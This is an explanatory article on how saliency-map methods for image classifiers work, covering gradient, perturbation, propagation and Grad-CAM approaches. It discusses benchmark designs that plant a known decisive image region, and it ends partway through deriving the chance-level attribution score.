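# How saliency maps compare with chance when the decisive image region is known

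## What is a saliency map, and how do the popular methods make one?

A saliency map gives each pixel in an image a score for its importance to an image classifier's output. Software usually shows the map as a heatmap, with bright spots where the scores are high. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for computing saliency maps. These methods use different definitions of importance, so two of them can produce very different maps for the same image and classifier.

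The classifier is nearly always a neural network. It takes the pixel values of an image, written $x$, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before by learned weights, adds them up, and often adds a constant called a bias. Between layers most of these networks apply a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, the function relu(z) = max(z, 0), which passes positive numbers on and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer gives one score $S_c(x)$ for every class $c$, and the prediction is the class with the highest score:

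$$\text{class}(x) = \operatorname{argmax}_c S_c(x)$$

Many networks then convert the scores into probabilities that add up to one, but saliency methods mostly use the raw score. A class's probability can rise just because the scores of other classes fall. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the raw score for this reason when generating pictures typical of a class. Each saliency map is for one image and one class. If a photograph shows a monkey and a spoon, the map for "monkey" should be bright on the monkey and the map for "spoon" on the spoon.

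### What the maps are for

People usually want a saliency map because they suspect that a classifier gets the right answers from the wrong part of the image. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, illustrate this with X-rays. Suppose a network learns to detect cancer from images taken at a general hospital and a specialised cancer centre. The centre's images show cancer much more often, and they also have a small timestamp in the top-left corner. The timestamp therefore predicts cancer, and the network can score well by relying on it. At a hospital that stamps every image, or none, the network's accuracy would fall sharply.

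Anyone who suspects that a model relies on the timestamp can run the same X-ray with and without it and compare the scores. But nobody can list every possible artefact in advance. Saliency maps seem to avoid this problem, because researchers can look at where the bright pixels lie without first suspecting a particular artefact. According to Zhou and colleagues, medical researchers now widely train a model and then inspect its maps. This works only if the maps do not miss regions that the model relies on.

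A reader can't tell whether a map has missed something just by looking at it. A map is *plausible* if it agrees with what a person would expect to matter, and *faithful* if it reflects what the model uses. If the cancer detector relied on the timestamp in the corner, a map that was bright on the tumour and dark in the corner would be plausible but unfaithful. This would do harm, because a radiologist would find the map convincing and the hospital would trust the model. Conversely, a map full of scattered specks looks like a failure but might be faithful, since the network might use scattered specks.

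*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) shows how easily plausibility and faithfulness get mixed up. Its authors wanted to remove the specks from saliency maps, but conceded that nobody could tell beforehand whether this noise reflected something true about the network. With no known right answer to compare with, they judged their maps by eye, partly on a random sample of 200 images. Zhou and colleagues object that it is not clear a saliency map should be smooth at all. In their view, agreement with human judgement is evidence only of plausibility. To get evidence of faithfulness, researchers need an experiment in which they have arranged beforehand which pixels the network must use.

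### Families of methods

Most methods belong to one of three families. Gradient-based methods take the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel. Perturbation-based methods hide or change parts of the image and record how the score changes. Propagation-based methods pass the score back through the network, layer by layer, under special rules. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics, instead uses four groups, one of them for methods derived from game theory. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele) puts the gradient and propagation methods together and reserves a separate family for Grad-CAM and its relatives. The labels matter little except for Grad-CAM and the method that image studies call "SHAP", which are both explained below.

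### Gradient-based methods

The plain **Gradient** method starts from the case where the answer is obvious. If a classifier were linear, with score $S_c(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the size of each weight in $w$ would show how much its pixel mattered. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score. The map therefore consists of

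$$M_i(x) = \left| \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

for each pixel $i$. Backpropagation, the algorithm that also serves to train networks, finds all these derivatives in a single backward pass. A colour image has three of them per pixel, for red, green and blue. Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest in absolute value, while Zhou and colleagues add the three absolute values up.

Some implementations keep the sign of the derivative, which is useful for some images but not others. A dark ball on a bright background gives negative derivatives where a white ball on a dark background gives positive ones, so in ordinary photographs the sign is a poor guide to whether the ball counts for or against the class. Smilkov and colleagues got clearer maps of photographs by taking absolute values. The handwritten digits in their data are always white on black, so a positive derivative there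 indicates evidence for the class.

A derivative measures the effect of a tiny change, so the brightest pixels in a Gradient map are those where such a change would move the score most. They are not necessarily the pixels that contributed most to the score. Once a feature has raised the score as far as it can, changing the feature slightly has no effect and the derivative is zero. Researchers call this saturation, and several later methods are attempts to deal with it.

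**SmoothGrad** deals with a different defect. Smilkov and colleagues took one image and moved it a very short way in a random direction, so short that the two ends looked identical to a person and the network classified every image in between correctly. Along the way, the derivatives for a single pixel swung sharply. They concluded that much of the speckle in a Gradient map might be meaningless local variation, and that an average over nearby images would be more informative than the value at one point:

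$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} M(x + \epsilon_k), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The method makes $n$ copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to each, computes a Gradient map for every copy and averages the maps. They found that the maps looked best with noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, and that using more than 50 copies changed little. Zhou and colleagues use 50 copies and 15 per cent noise.

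The order of averaging and taking the absolute value matters, though papers do not always make clear which comes first. If a pixel's derivative is +1 in half of the copies and −1 in the other half, averaging the signed derivatives gives 0, while averaging their absolute values gives 1. Sarpong and Commey point out that the signed average is exactly the gradient of a blurred version of the network, whereas the average of absolute values is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

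**Integrated Gradients** is aimed at saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, compare the image with a *reference input* $x'$, an "empty" image that stands for the absence of any feature. For photographs it is often plain black. The method fades the reference into the real image along a straight line, computes the gradient at each step, and adds the gradients up:

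$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral. A feature that has saturated in the full image may still have a large derivative when the image is half dark, and the sum includes that derivative. The pixel scores sum to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, a property called completeness, because adding up the changes in the score along the line gives the whole change from one end to the other.

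The result depends on the choice of reference, and two references can give different answers without either being wrong. Sarpong and Commey give a minimal example, the function $x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the reference, each input gets ½. With (1, 0) as the reference, the first input gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second differs from the reference.

The factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ in front of the integral also gives 0 to any pixel that equals its reference, however the network uses that pixel. Smilkov and colleagues describe the same effect for methods that multiply a gradient by the pixel value. If black is 0, the map cannot highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises the ball. They add that the multiplication can copy a sharp edge from the photograph into the map even if the gradients have no edge there. A map may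 therefore look crisp and sensible only because of the photograph.

### Shapley values, and what "SHAP" means

**Shapley values** come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to share out the winnings of a team. Let the players join one at a time in some order, and credit each with the amount by which the winnings rise on arrival. Then average over all possible orders. For an image the players are the pixels, the winnings are the class score, and an absent pixel takes its value from a reference input. Writing $v(T)$ for the score when only the pixels in the set $T$ are present, and $d$ for the number of pixels, the credit for pixel $i$ is

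$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \not\ni i} \frac{|T|! \, (d - |T| - 1)!}{d!} \, \big[ v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T) \big]$$

The fraction is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of $T$ arrive before $i$. Shapley proved that this is the only scheme that meets four reasonable conditions: the credits add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal credit, a player who never changes any group's value gets no credit, and a player's credit in the sum of two games is the sum of that player's credits in each.

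An exact calculation needs the score for each of the $2^d$ subsets of an image's $d$ pixels. Sarpong and Commey call this generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, and even a small image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000.

SHAP is a family of approximations to these values, and its members work in quite different ways. KernelSHAP runs the model on many partly hidden inputs and fits a regression. DeepSHAP builds on DeepLIFT, a propagation-based method, as *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) explains. **GradientSHAP** averages Integrated Gradients over many reference inputs, drawn from the data instead of fixed at black:

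$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{x', \, \alpha} \left[ (x_i - x'_i) \, \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \right]$$

Here $x'$ is a randomly chosen image and $\alpha$ is a random position between 0 and 1 on the line from $x'$ to $x$. The average is also called Expected Gradients. Zhou and colleagues use "SHAP" to mean GradientSHAP in their results on photographs, with their whole test set as the pool of references. Image studies commonly use "SHAP" for this gradient-based method, even though the name suggests game theory.

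Integrated Gradients is related to Shapley values, but the two methods can give different results. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of the function min(x1, x2) at the point (1, 3), with (0, 0) as the reference. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to x1, because x1 is the smaller input all along the straight line from the reference to the point. Shapley values split the output equally, because raising either input alone leaves it at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues call it somewhat subjective to prefer one result.

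### Perturbation-based methods

**Occlusion** needs no calculus. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across the image and recorded the classifier's output at each position. The score for a patch $p$ is the drop that covering it causes:

$$\phi_p = S_c(x) - S_c(x \text{ with } p \text{ covered})$$

In one of their pictures, a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's top guess became "tennis ball". The method works on any classifier, even one whose inner workings are secret. It is slower than computing a gradient because each position of the square takes a separate run. Rao and colleagues used a 16-pixel square that moves 8 pixels at a time, which takes 729 runs on an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The result also depends on the size of the square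 and what fills it. The network may respond to a grey square itself, and partly covered photographs are unlike anything in its training data.

**LIME**, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, hides many parts at once. A segmentation algorithm first cuts the image into superpixels, patches of similar colour. LIME then makes many copies of the image with a random selection of superpixels hidden, runs the classifier on each, and fits a linear function $g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_k \phi_k z_k$ to the outputs, where $z_k$ is 1 if superpixel $k$ is visible and 0 if not. The fit minimises

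$$\sum_z \pi(z) \, \big( S_c(x_z) - g(z) \big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

The weight $\pi(z)$ is larger for copies that resemble the original, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated fits. Each coefficient $\phi_k$ is the score for every pixel in its superpixel, so the map can be no finer than the segmentation. If the segmentation does not separate a faint watermark from its surroundings, their scores are mixed. KernelSHAP uses a particular choice of $\pi$ and no penalty, which makes the coefficients equal to Shapley values. LIME's usual weights do not produce Shapley values.

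### Propagation-based methods

**Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP)** treats the class score as a fixed quantity of "relevance" and distributes it backwards. Suppose unit $j$ in some layer has relevance $R_j$. In the forward pass, unit $i$ in the layer below contributed $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ to it, its own value times the connecting weight. The basic rule gives $i$ a share in proportion:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} \, R_j$$

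Repeating this step down to the pixels produces the map. In principle, each layer's relevance adds up to the original score, though bias terms complicate this sum. The shares become very large when the denominator is close to zero, so a common variant, the ε-rule, adds a small constant to the denominator. The γ-rule favours positive contributions, and practitioners often use different rules in different layers. "LRP" therefore refers to a set of methods, and a result for one rule may not hold for another.

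The basic rule is also closely related to the gradient methods. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in the DeepLIFT paper *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe earlier findings that the original rules are equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input, up to a scaling factor and ignoring fixes for numerical stability. DeepLIFT instead propagates the difference from a reference input.

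**Deconvolution**, from the same Zeiler and Fergus paper as occlusion, runs the network in reverse to show what pattern in the image excited a given unit in a middle layer. It keeps that unit's activity, sets the rest of the layer to zero, and reverses each operation layer by layer down to the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this is almost the same calculation as a gradient and differs only at the ReLUs. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal at a ReLU whose input was negative in the forward pass. Deconvolution blocks it if the returning signal itself is negative, whatever the ReLU's input was in the forward pass. As a result, evidence against a class can disappear from the map.

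### Grad-CAM

**Grad-CAM** does not start from the pixels at all. Most image classifiers are convolutional networks, whose layers consist of *feature maps*, small grids that record where in the image a learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps $A^k$ of a late layer, usually the last that still has a spatial layout, and weights each by the average derivative of the class score with respect to its $Z$ cells:

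$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{u,v} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{uv}}, \qquad L = \text{relu}\Big( \sum_k \alpha_k A^k \Big)$$

Software then enlarges the coarse grid $L$ to the size of the image. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, ResNet-34, a standard network with 34 layers, produces a 7 by 7 grid, so each cell covers a block 32 pixels wide. For networks of this type, the method gives the same map as its predecessor, Class Activation Mapping.

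Grad-CAM fits none of the three families neatly, because it uses a derivative but scores late-layer activations instead of pixels. Rao and colleagues point out that it is also hard to compare with the other methods, because it explains only the last part of the network, from the feature maps to the score. That is an easier task than explaining the whole route from the pixels.

### Two pixels, several answers

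A function small enough to work out by hand shows how far apart the methods are. Let an "image" have two pixels, with values between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and let the score be

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1 + x_2, \, 1)$$

A small network can compute $f$ as relu(x1 + x2) − relu(x1 + x2 − 1). If each pixel is either black (0) or white (1), $f$ is a logical "or", because one white pixel gives the full score of 1 and a second adds nothing. Shrikumar and colleagues use a similar network to illustrate saturation. In the image to explain, both pixels are white, so the first ReLU gives 2, the second gives 1, and the score is 1.

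The Gradient method gives both pixels 0, because each derivative is 1 through the first ReLU minus 1 through the second. SmoothGrad gives them almost 0. With noise of standard deviation 0.15, the sum of the pixels drops below 1, where the derivative is no longer zero, in only about one draw in a million. Occlusion, which here blacks out one pixel at a time, also gives both pixels 0, because the other pixel stays white and the score stays at 1.

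The basic LRP rule also gives each pixel 0, but in more steps. The output has relevance 1, and the two ReLUs contributed 2 and −1 to it, so they receive relevance 2 and −1. The first ReLU passes 1 to each pixel. The second ReLU's inputs are 1 from each pixel and −1 from the bias, which sum to 1, so the rule splits its relevance of −1 into −1 for each pixel and +1 for the bias. Each pixel therefore ends with 1 − 1 = 0, and the bias receives the entire score.

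Integrated Gradients starts from black and passes through the points (α, α). The derivatives are 1 until α reaches ½, where the pixels sum to 1, and 0 after that, so each pixel gets 0.5. Shapley values also give each pixel 0.5, the average of the 1 it adds to the score when it is revealed first and the 0 it adds when it is revealed second. LIME has four possible copies to score, and the score is 0 when both pixels are hidden and 1 otherwise. An unweighted linear fit to these scores gives each pixel a coefficient of 0.5.

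| Method | Score of each pixel |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 |
| SmoothGrad, noise 0.15 | practically 0 |
| Occlusion, one pixel at a time | 0 |
| LRP, basic rule, bias counted in the denominator | 0 |
| GradientSHAP, four references | 0.125 |
| Integrated Gradients from black | 0.5 |
| Shapley values, absent = black | 0.5 |
| LIME, unweighted | 0.5 |
| Deconvolution | 1 |

The methods disagree because they use different comparison images. Gradient uses points close to the original image and occlusion uses copies with one pixel hidden, and changing either pixel alone in this way doesn't affect the output. Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and LIME also include the black image, where turning on either pixel alone produces the full change in output. The scores therefore depend on how much weight the black image gets. GradientSHAP, with the four black-and-white images as equally likely references,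 gives each pixel 0.125, since only the all-black reference contributes. LIME usually gives less weight to copies unlike the original, which also lowers its scores. With weights of 1, ½ and ¼ for zero, one and two hidden pixels, the coefficients fall from ½ to ⅓.

For the propagation-based methods, the scores also depend on how the network computes the function. For pixel values of 0 and above, 1 − relu(1 − x1 − x2) is another way to write the same function, so every method in the table that uses only the function gives both versions the same scores. Deconvolution gives each pixel 1 in the first version, because it discards the negative signal that should have cancelled the positive one, and 0 in the second, where the only signal is negative. LRP's scores also change if the implementation leaves biases out of the denominator, as some do. With the ε-rule, each pixel then gets about 0.5 in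 the first version and 0 in the second.

Sundararajan and colleagues consider this dependence a fundamental weakness of LRP and DeepLIFT, because they think two networks with identical outputs should get identical explanations. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) makes the same criticism. But Sarpong and Commey think LRP with standard rules passes the test on certain kinds of network. The example is consistent with their view, because the rule that counts the bias gives 0 both times.

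The numbers in the table are correct and the function is fully known, but the zeros are a practical problem for someone looking for artefacts. If the cancer centre printed its timestamp in two corners, and either stamp were enough for the full score, covering one corner at a time would not change the score. Both corners would stay dark on the map, even though the network used nothing else.

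## How can an experimenter know which pixels a classifier used?

Suppose a network labels a photograph "baseball bat" and its saliency map is bright on the player's glove. The map may be wrong, or it may be right because bats and gloves appear together so often that the network learned to recognise a bat by the glove. An experimenter can't tell which from the photograph, and comparing the map with a person's outline of the bat would only test whether the map looks plausible to a person.

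Some researchers test maps on ordinary photographs anyway, by deleting pixels. One common test removes the highest-scoring pixels and measures how much the prediction changes. Zhou and colleagues object that this fails when either of two features is enough. In the two-pixel example above, where one white pixel gives the full score, whichever pixel was removed first would look useless. Another test deletes the high-scoring pixels from the whole dataset, trains a new network, and counts the map as good if accuracy falls. But if the new network does equally well using a different feature from the one the original relied on, accuracy stays the same and a correct map fails the test.

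Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, point out a further problem that also affects occlusion: the network was never trained on photographs with holes in them. Retraining solves this, but the result then applies to a different network from the one that the map explains.

An experimenter can alter the images and labels before training so that the network can reach high accuracy only by using pixels they have chosen.

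### Planting a feature that the network must use

Adding a feature that predicts the label is not enough. If an experimenter stamped a watermark on every X-ray that shows cancer, a network could still ignore the watermark and look for tumours, as doctors do. A map that left the watermark dark would then be correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore weaken the link between the original image and its label before they add anything. With two classes, the procedure has four steps:

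1. For each image, keep the original label with probability $r$, and otherwise switch it to the other class.
2. Change part of the image according to the new label. For example, put a watermark on every image whose new label is "positive" and leave the others alone.
3. Train a network on the changed images and the new labels.
4. Measure its accuracy on changed images that it has not seen before.

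The relabelling limits how well a network can do without the planted feature. At best, such a network recognises the original class perfectly. The new label matches the original class in a fraction $r$ of the images, so the network is right that often. If $r$ is below one half, it does better by always giving the opposite answer, which is right in a fraction $1 - r$ of the images. A network that ignores the planted feature therefore has an expected accuracy of at most

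$$p^* = \max(r, \, 1 - r)$$

With $r = 0.8$ the cap is 80 per cent. With $r = 0.5$ the new labels are random, and the cap is 50 per cent. For more than two classes, the cap is the largest value of $R_{ij}$, the probability that an image of class $i$ receives the label $j$. With three classes, an experimenter could keep each label with probability 0.4 and switch it to either of the others with probability 0.3 each. No network's expected accuracy could then exceed 40 per cent without using the planted feature.

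The planted feature makes accuracy above $p^*$ possible. If the watermark is on every positive image and no negative one, a network that detects it can be right every time. So a network whose expected accuracy is above $p^*$ must be using the planted feature. This argument doesn't depend on the network's design or on any saliency method, so it can be used to check any such method. Accuracy must be measured on new images, because a large network can memorise coin-toss labels for the images it trained on.

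### Ruling out luck

Expected accuracy is an average over all possible images, and a real test set is finite. A network that ignores the watermark might happen to guess well. For a test set of $N$ images, Zhou and colleagues bound the probability that such a network reaches an accuracy of $p$ or more by a sum of binomial probabilities:

$$\sum_{n = \lfloor pN \rfloor}^{N} \binom{N}{n} (p^*)^n (1 - p^*)^{N - n}$$

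They set aside 100 test images per class, so a test on two classes has 200. Let $r = 0.5$ and suppose that a network gets 95 per cent, or 190 images, right. The number of ways to get 190 or more right out of 200 is about $2.4 \times 10^{16}$. There are $2^{200}$, or about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$, equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers. The probability is therefore

$$\frac{2.4 \times 10^{16}}{1.6 \times 10^{60}} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{-44}$$

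Even in an experiment with a thousand networks, nobody needs to worry about an accident of this kind.

High accuracy is much weaker evidence that a network used the watermark when $r$ is close to 1. With $r = 0.9$, a network that ignored the watermark but recognised the original classes perfectly would have about a 0.8 per cent chance of reaching 95 per cent accuracy on 200 images. Among a hundred such networks, at least one would probably do so. An experimenter who wants to keep most of the original labels needs a larger test set or a higher accuracy.

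The choice of $r$ also affects what an experimenter can conclude from the network's accuracy. With $r = 0.9$, a network that passes must use the watermark for something, but it may also use the original content of the image, and there is no single correct way to divide credit between the two. With $r = 0.5$, the original content is useless for predicting the label, so a nearly perfect network must get nearly all its accuracy from the planted feature. Zhou and colleagues therefore expect nearly all the weight of the map to fall there. They concede that a network with 95 per cent accuracy might sometimes respond to something else, but consider the effect too small to matter.

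A drawback of coin-toss labels is that a network trained on photographs of two bird species with $r = 0.5$ does not need to learn anything about birds. It becomes an artefact detector, and a saliency method might perform differently on it than on a network that has learned a hard task and also picked up an artefact. Zhou and colleagues compare their experiments to the unit tests that programmers run on small pieces of software. They recommend that developers test a saliency method on a network of this kind before applying it to the one they care about.

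### Where the map ought to be bright

The test is informative only if the planted change is local. If the experimenter shifted the colour of the whole image, every pixel would be part of the feature and every possible map would pass.

A network can use the absence of a feature, so the pixels it used are not always the ones the experimenter changed in that image. Suppose that positive images have a watermark along the top edge and negative images have one along the bottom edge. A network could classify every image correctly using only the top edge, outputting "positive" if there is a watermark there and "negative" if there is not. For a negative image, a correct map of this network would be bright along the top edge, where there is no watermark, and dark on the watermark at the bottom. An experimenter who counted only the bottom edge would wrongly score this map as a failure.

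Zhou and colleagues therefore use the union of all the places that any of the possible changes could affect. If $\phi_l(x)$ is the set of pixels that change number $l$ would alter in image $x$, the target region is

$$\phi_\cup(x) = \bigcup_l \phi_l(x)$$

In the example, the target region consists of both edges, whether the image is positive or negative. If only positive images get a watermark, the target region in a negative image is where the watermark would have been. In the paper's experiments, the watermark appears at a random position inside a rectangle, and the target region covers every position it could take.

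The union keeps correct maps from failing, but it also allows some incorrect ones to pass. In the example, a map that is bright along the bottom edge would pass, even though the network did not use those pixels. The test is therefore better at detecting incorrect maps than at confirming correct ones. It also becomes easier to pass as the target region grows, because a larger region will contain more of any map's weight.

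### Earlier designs with pasted objects

Yang and Kim had already built a dataset with some of these properties. They cut objects out of photographs and pasted them at random positions on photographs of scenes, so that a dog might appear in a bedroom, for example. They made 1,000 images for each combination of ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene. They then trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. The object network scored 91.1 per cent on the composite images, and 93.1 per cent when plain grey replaced the scene. The scene network scored 94.0 per cent on the composite images, and 95.5 per cent when the object was absent.

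Every object appears equally often in every scene, so the kind of scene gives no information about which object is present. A network that relied on the scene alone to name the object would average only 10 per cent accuracy. The accuracy argument therefore works here without relabelling, and the object network must be using something about the object.

Yang and Kim drew only relative conclusions from this dataset. An object matters more to the object network than to the scene network, so its average score should be higher in the object network's map. Of the saliency methods they tried, Grad-CAM showed the largest difference. Guided Backpropagation, which blocks the returning signal at a ReLU whenever either ordinary backpropagation or Deconvolution would, tended to give both networks similar maps.

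They also compared maps from the scene network alone. Removing the pasted object made this network more confident in 86.7 per cent of the images it had classified correctly, which suggests that the object was less useful than the scenery it covered. A map should therefore score that area lower when the object is present than when it is absent. Maps from Grad-CAM and the plain Gradient method did this most often.

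Finally, the experimenters adjusted the pixels in an image of a dog until pasting it into another image barely changed the network's output. In more than 80 per cent of the examples, most methods other than Grad-CAM and Gradient still scored the area much higher with the dog than without it. A map that highlights such a dog is plausible but unfaithful, because the dog has little effect on the output.

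Zhou and colleagues criticise the case where the object predicts the scene. In one of Yang and Kim's datasets, a dog appears in every picture of a bamboo forest and in no other kind of scene. Zhou and colleagues object that a network could still rely on the forest alone. Yang and Kim's figures partly support this. The network recognised 97 per cent of bamboo forests with the dog and 78 per cent without it, so it could identify most of them from the scenery. But Yang and Kim measured this drop rather than assuming that the network used the dog. They repeated the experiment with the dog in more and more kinds of scene, expecting it to matter less each time. The drop stayed between 14 and 21 percentage points when the dog appeared in one to six kinds of scene, and nearly vanished at seven or more. These results support a rough ordering of the dog's importance but not an exact value.

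Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) make a stronger claim with the second design. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, they put every bird on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest. Their network was 97 per cent accurate both on the backgrounds alone and with the animals in place. They took this to confirm that the network used the backgrounds, and compared the saliency maps with an "ideal" map that gives all the weight to the background.

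They compared the maps using structural similarity, which measures how alike two images look and equals 1 for identical images. Thirteen of the fifteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.1. They also tried a relaxed target, the ideal map weighted by the method's own map of the empty background, and scores rose to between 0.78 and 0.98. They considered the results good evidence that the methods detect the background. But the relaxed target contains the method's own output, so the scores against it partly measure the method's agreement with itself.

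Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same dataset and report, without giving figures, that it did well on the animals alone, on the backgrounds alone and on both together. Adebayo and colleagues had reported no test on the animals alone. Their 97 per cent result shows that the background was enough for their network, but it doesn't rule out that the animal mattered too. If either was enough on its own, the network was like the two-pixel function, and a map that gave some weight to the dog might have been faithful.

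Another difficulty is that the ideal map is bright everywhere except in a dog-shaped area, and the edge of that area traces the dog's outline. A network that recognised dogs by their outline could use the background pixels along this edge, so the ideal map would fit that network just as well as one that relied on the bamboo. Zhou and colleagues make the same objection to the cut-outs in Yang and Kim's dataset, and they avoid the problem by using a target region whose shape does not depend on the image's label.

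In Yang and Kim's checks, each network's accuracy fell to about 10 per cent when the images lacked the thing it had to name. Zhou and colleagues also say that the strangeness of these images might explain the fall. This is a minor problem because the scores that stayed high are more informative. The object network still scored 93.1 per cent on a grey background, so the strange images did not confuse it much.

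A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), comes close to a reply. Been Kim worked on this paper and on both earlier designs. The researchers credit Zhou and colleagues with a method that controls what a model depends on, and say that the two groups' findings agree overall, but their discussion of the earlier work does not address the objections.

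However, they changed how they check what a network uses. They added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of one age group and trained a network on them. They then took untagged X-rays that the network had assigned to other age groups, added the tag, and counted how often the prediction switched to the tagged group. If it switched in more than 85 per cent of cases, they said the network relied on the tag. If the figure was below 10 per cent for every artefact and class they tested, they called the network normal.

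This is direct evidence, because only the tag changed between the two predictions. But the experimenters did not change the labels, so the bones in the X-ray still predict the age group, and a network could respond strongly to the tag while also using the bones. The study's "right" map nevertheless puts all the weight on the tag, so Zhou and colleagues' main objection to the 2020 design applies here too.

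### Two meanings of "the right answer"

These disputes arise partly because "the right answer" can mean either the features responsible for the label in the process that produced the data, or the features that influence the model's prediction, even if they are artefacts. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) make this distinction in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*. They choose the second meaning, which is also what someone looking for artefacts needs to know.

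In experiments published in 2022, Adebayo and colleagues took tagged images and made saliency maps for two networks, one that relied on the tag and a normal one that ignored it. The table gives the structural similarity between each map and a map that marks only the tag.

| Method | Hand X-rays, network uses tag | Hand X-rays, network ignores tag | Dog photographs, network uses tag | Dog photographs, network ignores tag |
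|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

In this set of images the tag predicts the class perfectly. An experimenter who inferred from the data alone which pixels a network used would count a bright tag in the saliency map as a success for either network, but it is a false alarm for the network that ignores the tag. On the dog photographs the maps hardly distinguish the two networks, and the Gradient map resembles the tag-only map slightly more for the network that ignores the tag than for the other network.

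The similarity measure may exaggerate the problem. The tag-only map is dark nearly everywhere, so any mostly dark map may resemble it somewhat, wherever its few bright pixels are. The figures are therefore better evidence that the maps don't distinguish the two networks than of how much weight any map puts on the tag.

A network can also use a feature unrelated to the label, such as Zhou and colleagues' example of a white border around randomly chosen images. The network might lean towards "positive" whenever the border is present. A map of what the network uses should then highlight the border, but a map of what helps it classify correctly should not. Zhou and colleagues apply the second standard to methods that study contributions to performance. They add that relying on the border reduces accuracy, so the border's score should shrink towards zero as the network improves.

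An experimenter can make the right answer in the data match what the network uses by building the network by hand. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, warn that a right answer taken from the data may not fit an imperfect trained network. They pair artificial tables of data with small networks whose weights they set themselves, so they know the rule exactly. These networks are less realistic, since real networks learn their weights from data, and building them by hand becomes impractical for images. For their image datasets, Lee and colleagues say only that a good method, applied to a well-trained network, might score the foreground object higher than the background.

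Miró-Nicolau and colleagues instead measure what a trained network uses. They remove one part of an artificial image at a time and record how much the network's score falls. This is the same calculation as occlusion, except that the part is left out of the image rather than covered with a grey square. Like occlusion, it therefore gives both white pixels zero in the two-pixel function, so a map that gave each of them half the credit would count as wrong.

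Relabelling works with a trained network and avoids this problem, because the proof concerns the whole target region at once. But it does not make the two meanings fully equivalent. Zhou and colleagues write that pixels outside the target region cannot contribute to the network's high performance. With $r = 0.5$ those pixels have no relation to the label, yet they might still help. One change that Zhou and colleagues plant is a darker patch in the middle of the image. A network can detect whether the middle is unusually dark by comparing it with the surroundings. This makes the surroundings a suppressor, meaning that they carry no information about the label on their own but help the network use the part that does. A faithful map of that network would put some weight outside the target region, and the test would count this weight as an error.

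## What score would a random map get?

Suppose a saliency map puts 40 per cent of its weight inside the target region. If the region covers 5 per cent of the image, that is a strong result, because a random map would put only about 5 per cent there. If the region covers half the image, 40 per cent is worse than random. We therefore need to compare a map's score with the score of a map made without the model.

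### The chance level

Let an image have $D$ pixels with scores $s_1, \dots, s_D$, and let the target region $T$ contain a fraction $a$ of the pixels, its area share. Zhou and colleagues measure the attribution share, the fraction of the map's total weight that lies inside the region:

$$A = \frac{\sum_{i \in T} |s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D} |s_i|}$$

Now suppose that the scores have nothing to do with position, so that any shuffling of them among the pixels is equally likely. Every pixel then has the same expected fraction of the total weight. The $D$ fractions add up to 1, so each has an expected value of $1/D$. The region contains $aD$ pixels, and its expected share is

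$$E[A] = aD \times \frac{1}{D} = a$$

The chance level is the decisive region's share of the image area, $a$. This holds whether the random map has a few bright specks or many similar values, because the argument depends only on the symmetry between pixels. A map that gives every pixel the same score gets exactly $a$.

A map is *below chance* if its attribution share is smaller than the area share. Pixels inside the region then receive less attribution, on average, than pixels outside it.

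A single random map can miss the expected value, and how far it misses depends on the kind of map. If $c$ is the standard deviation of the absolute scores divided by their mean, the standard deviation of the share is approximately

$$c \, \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{D}}$$

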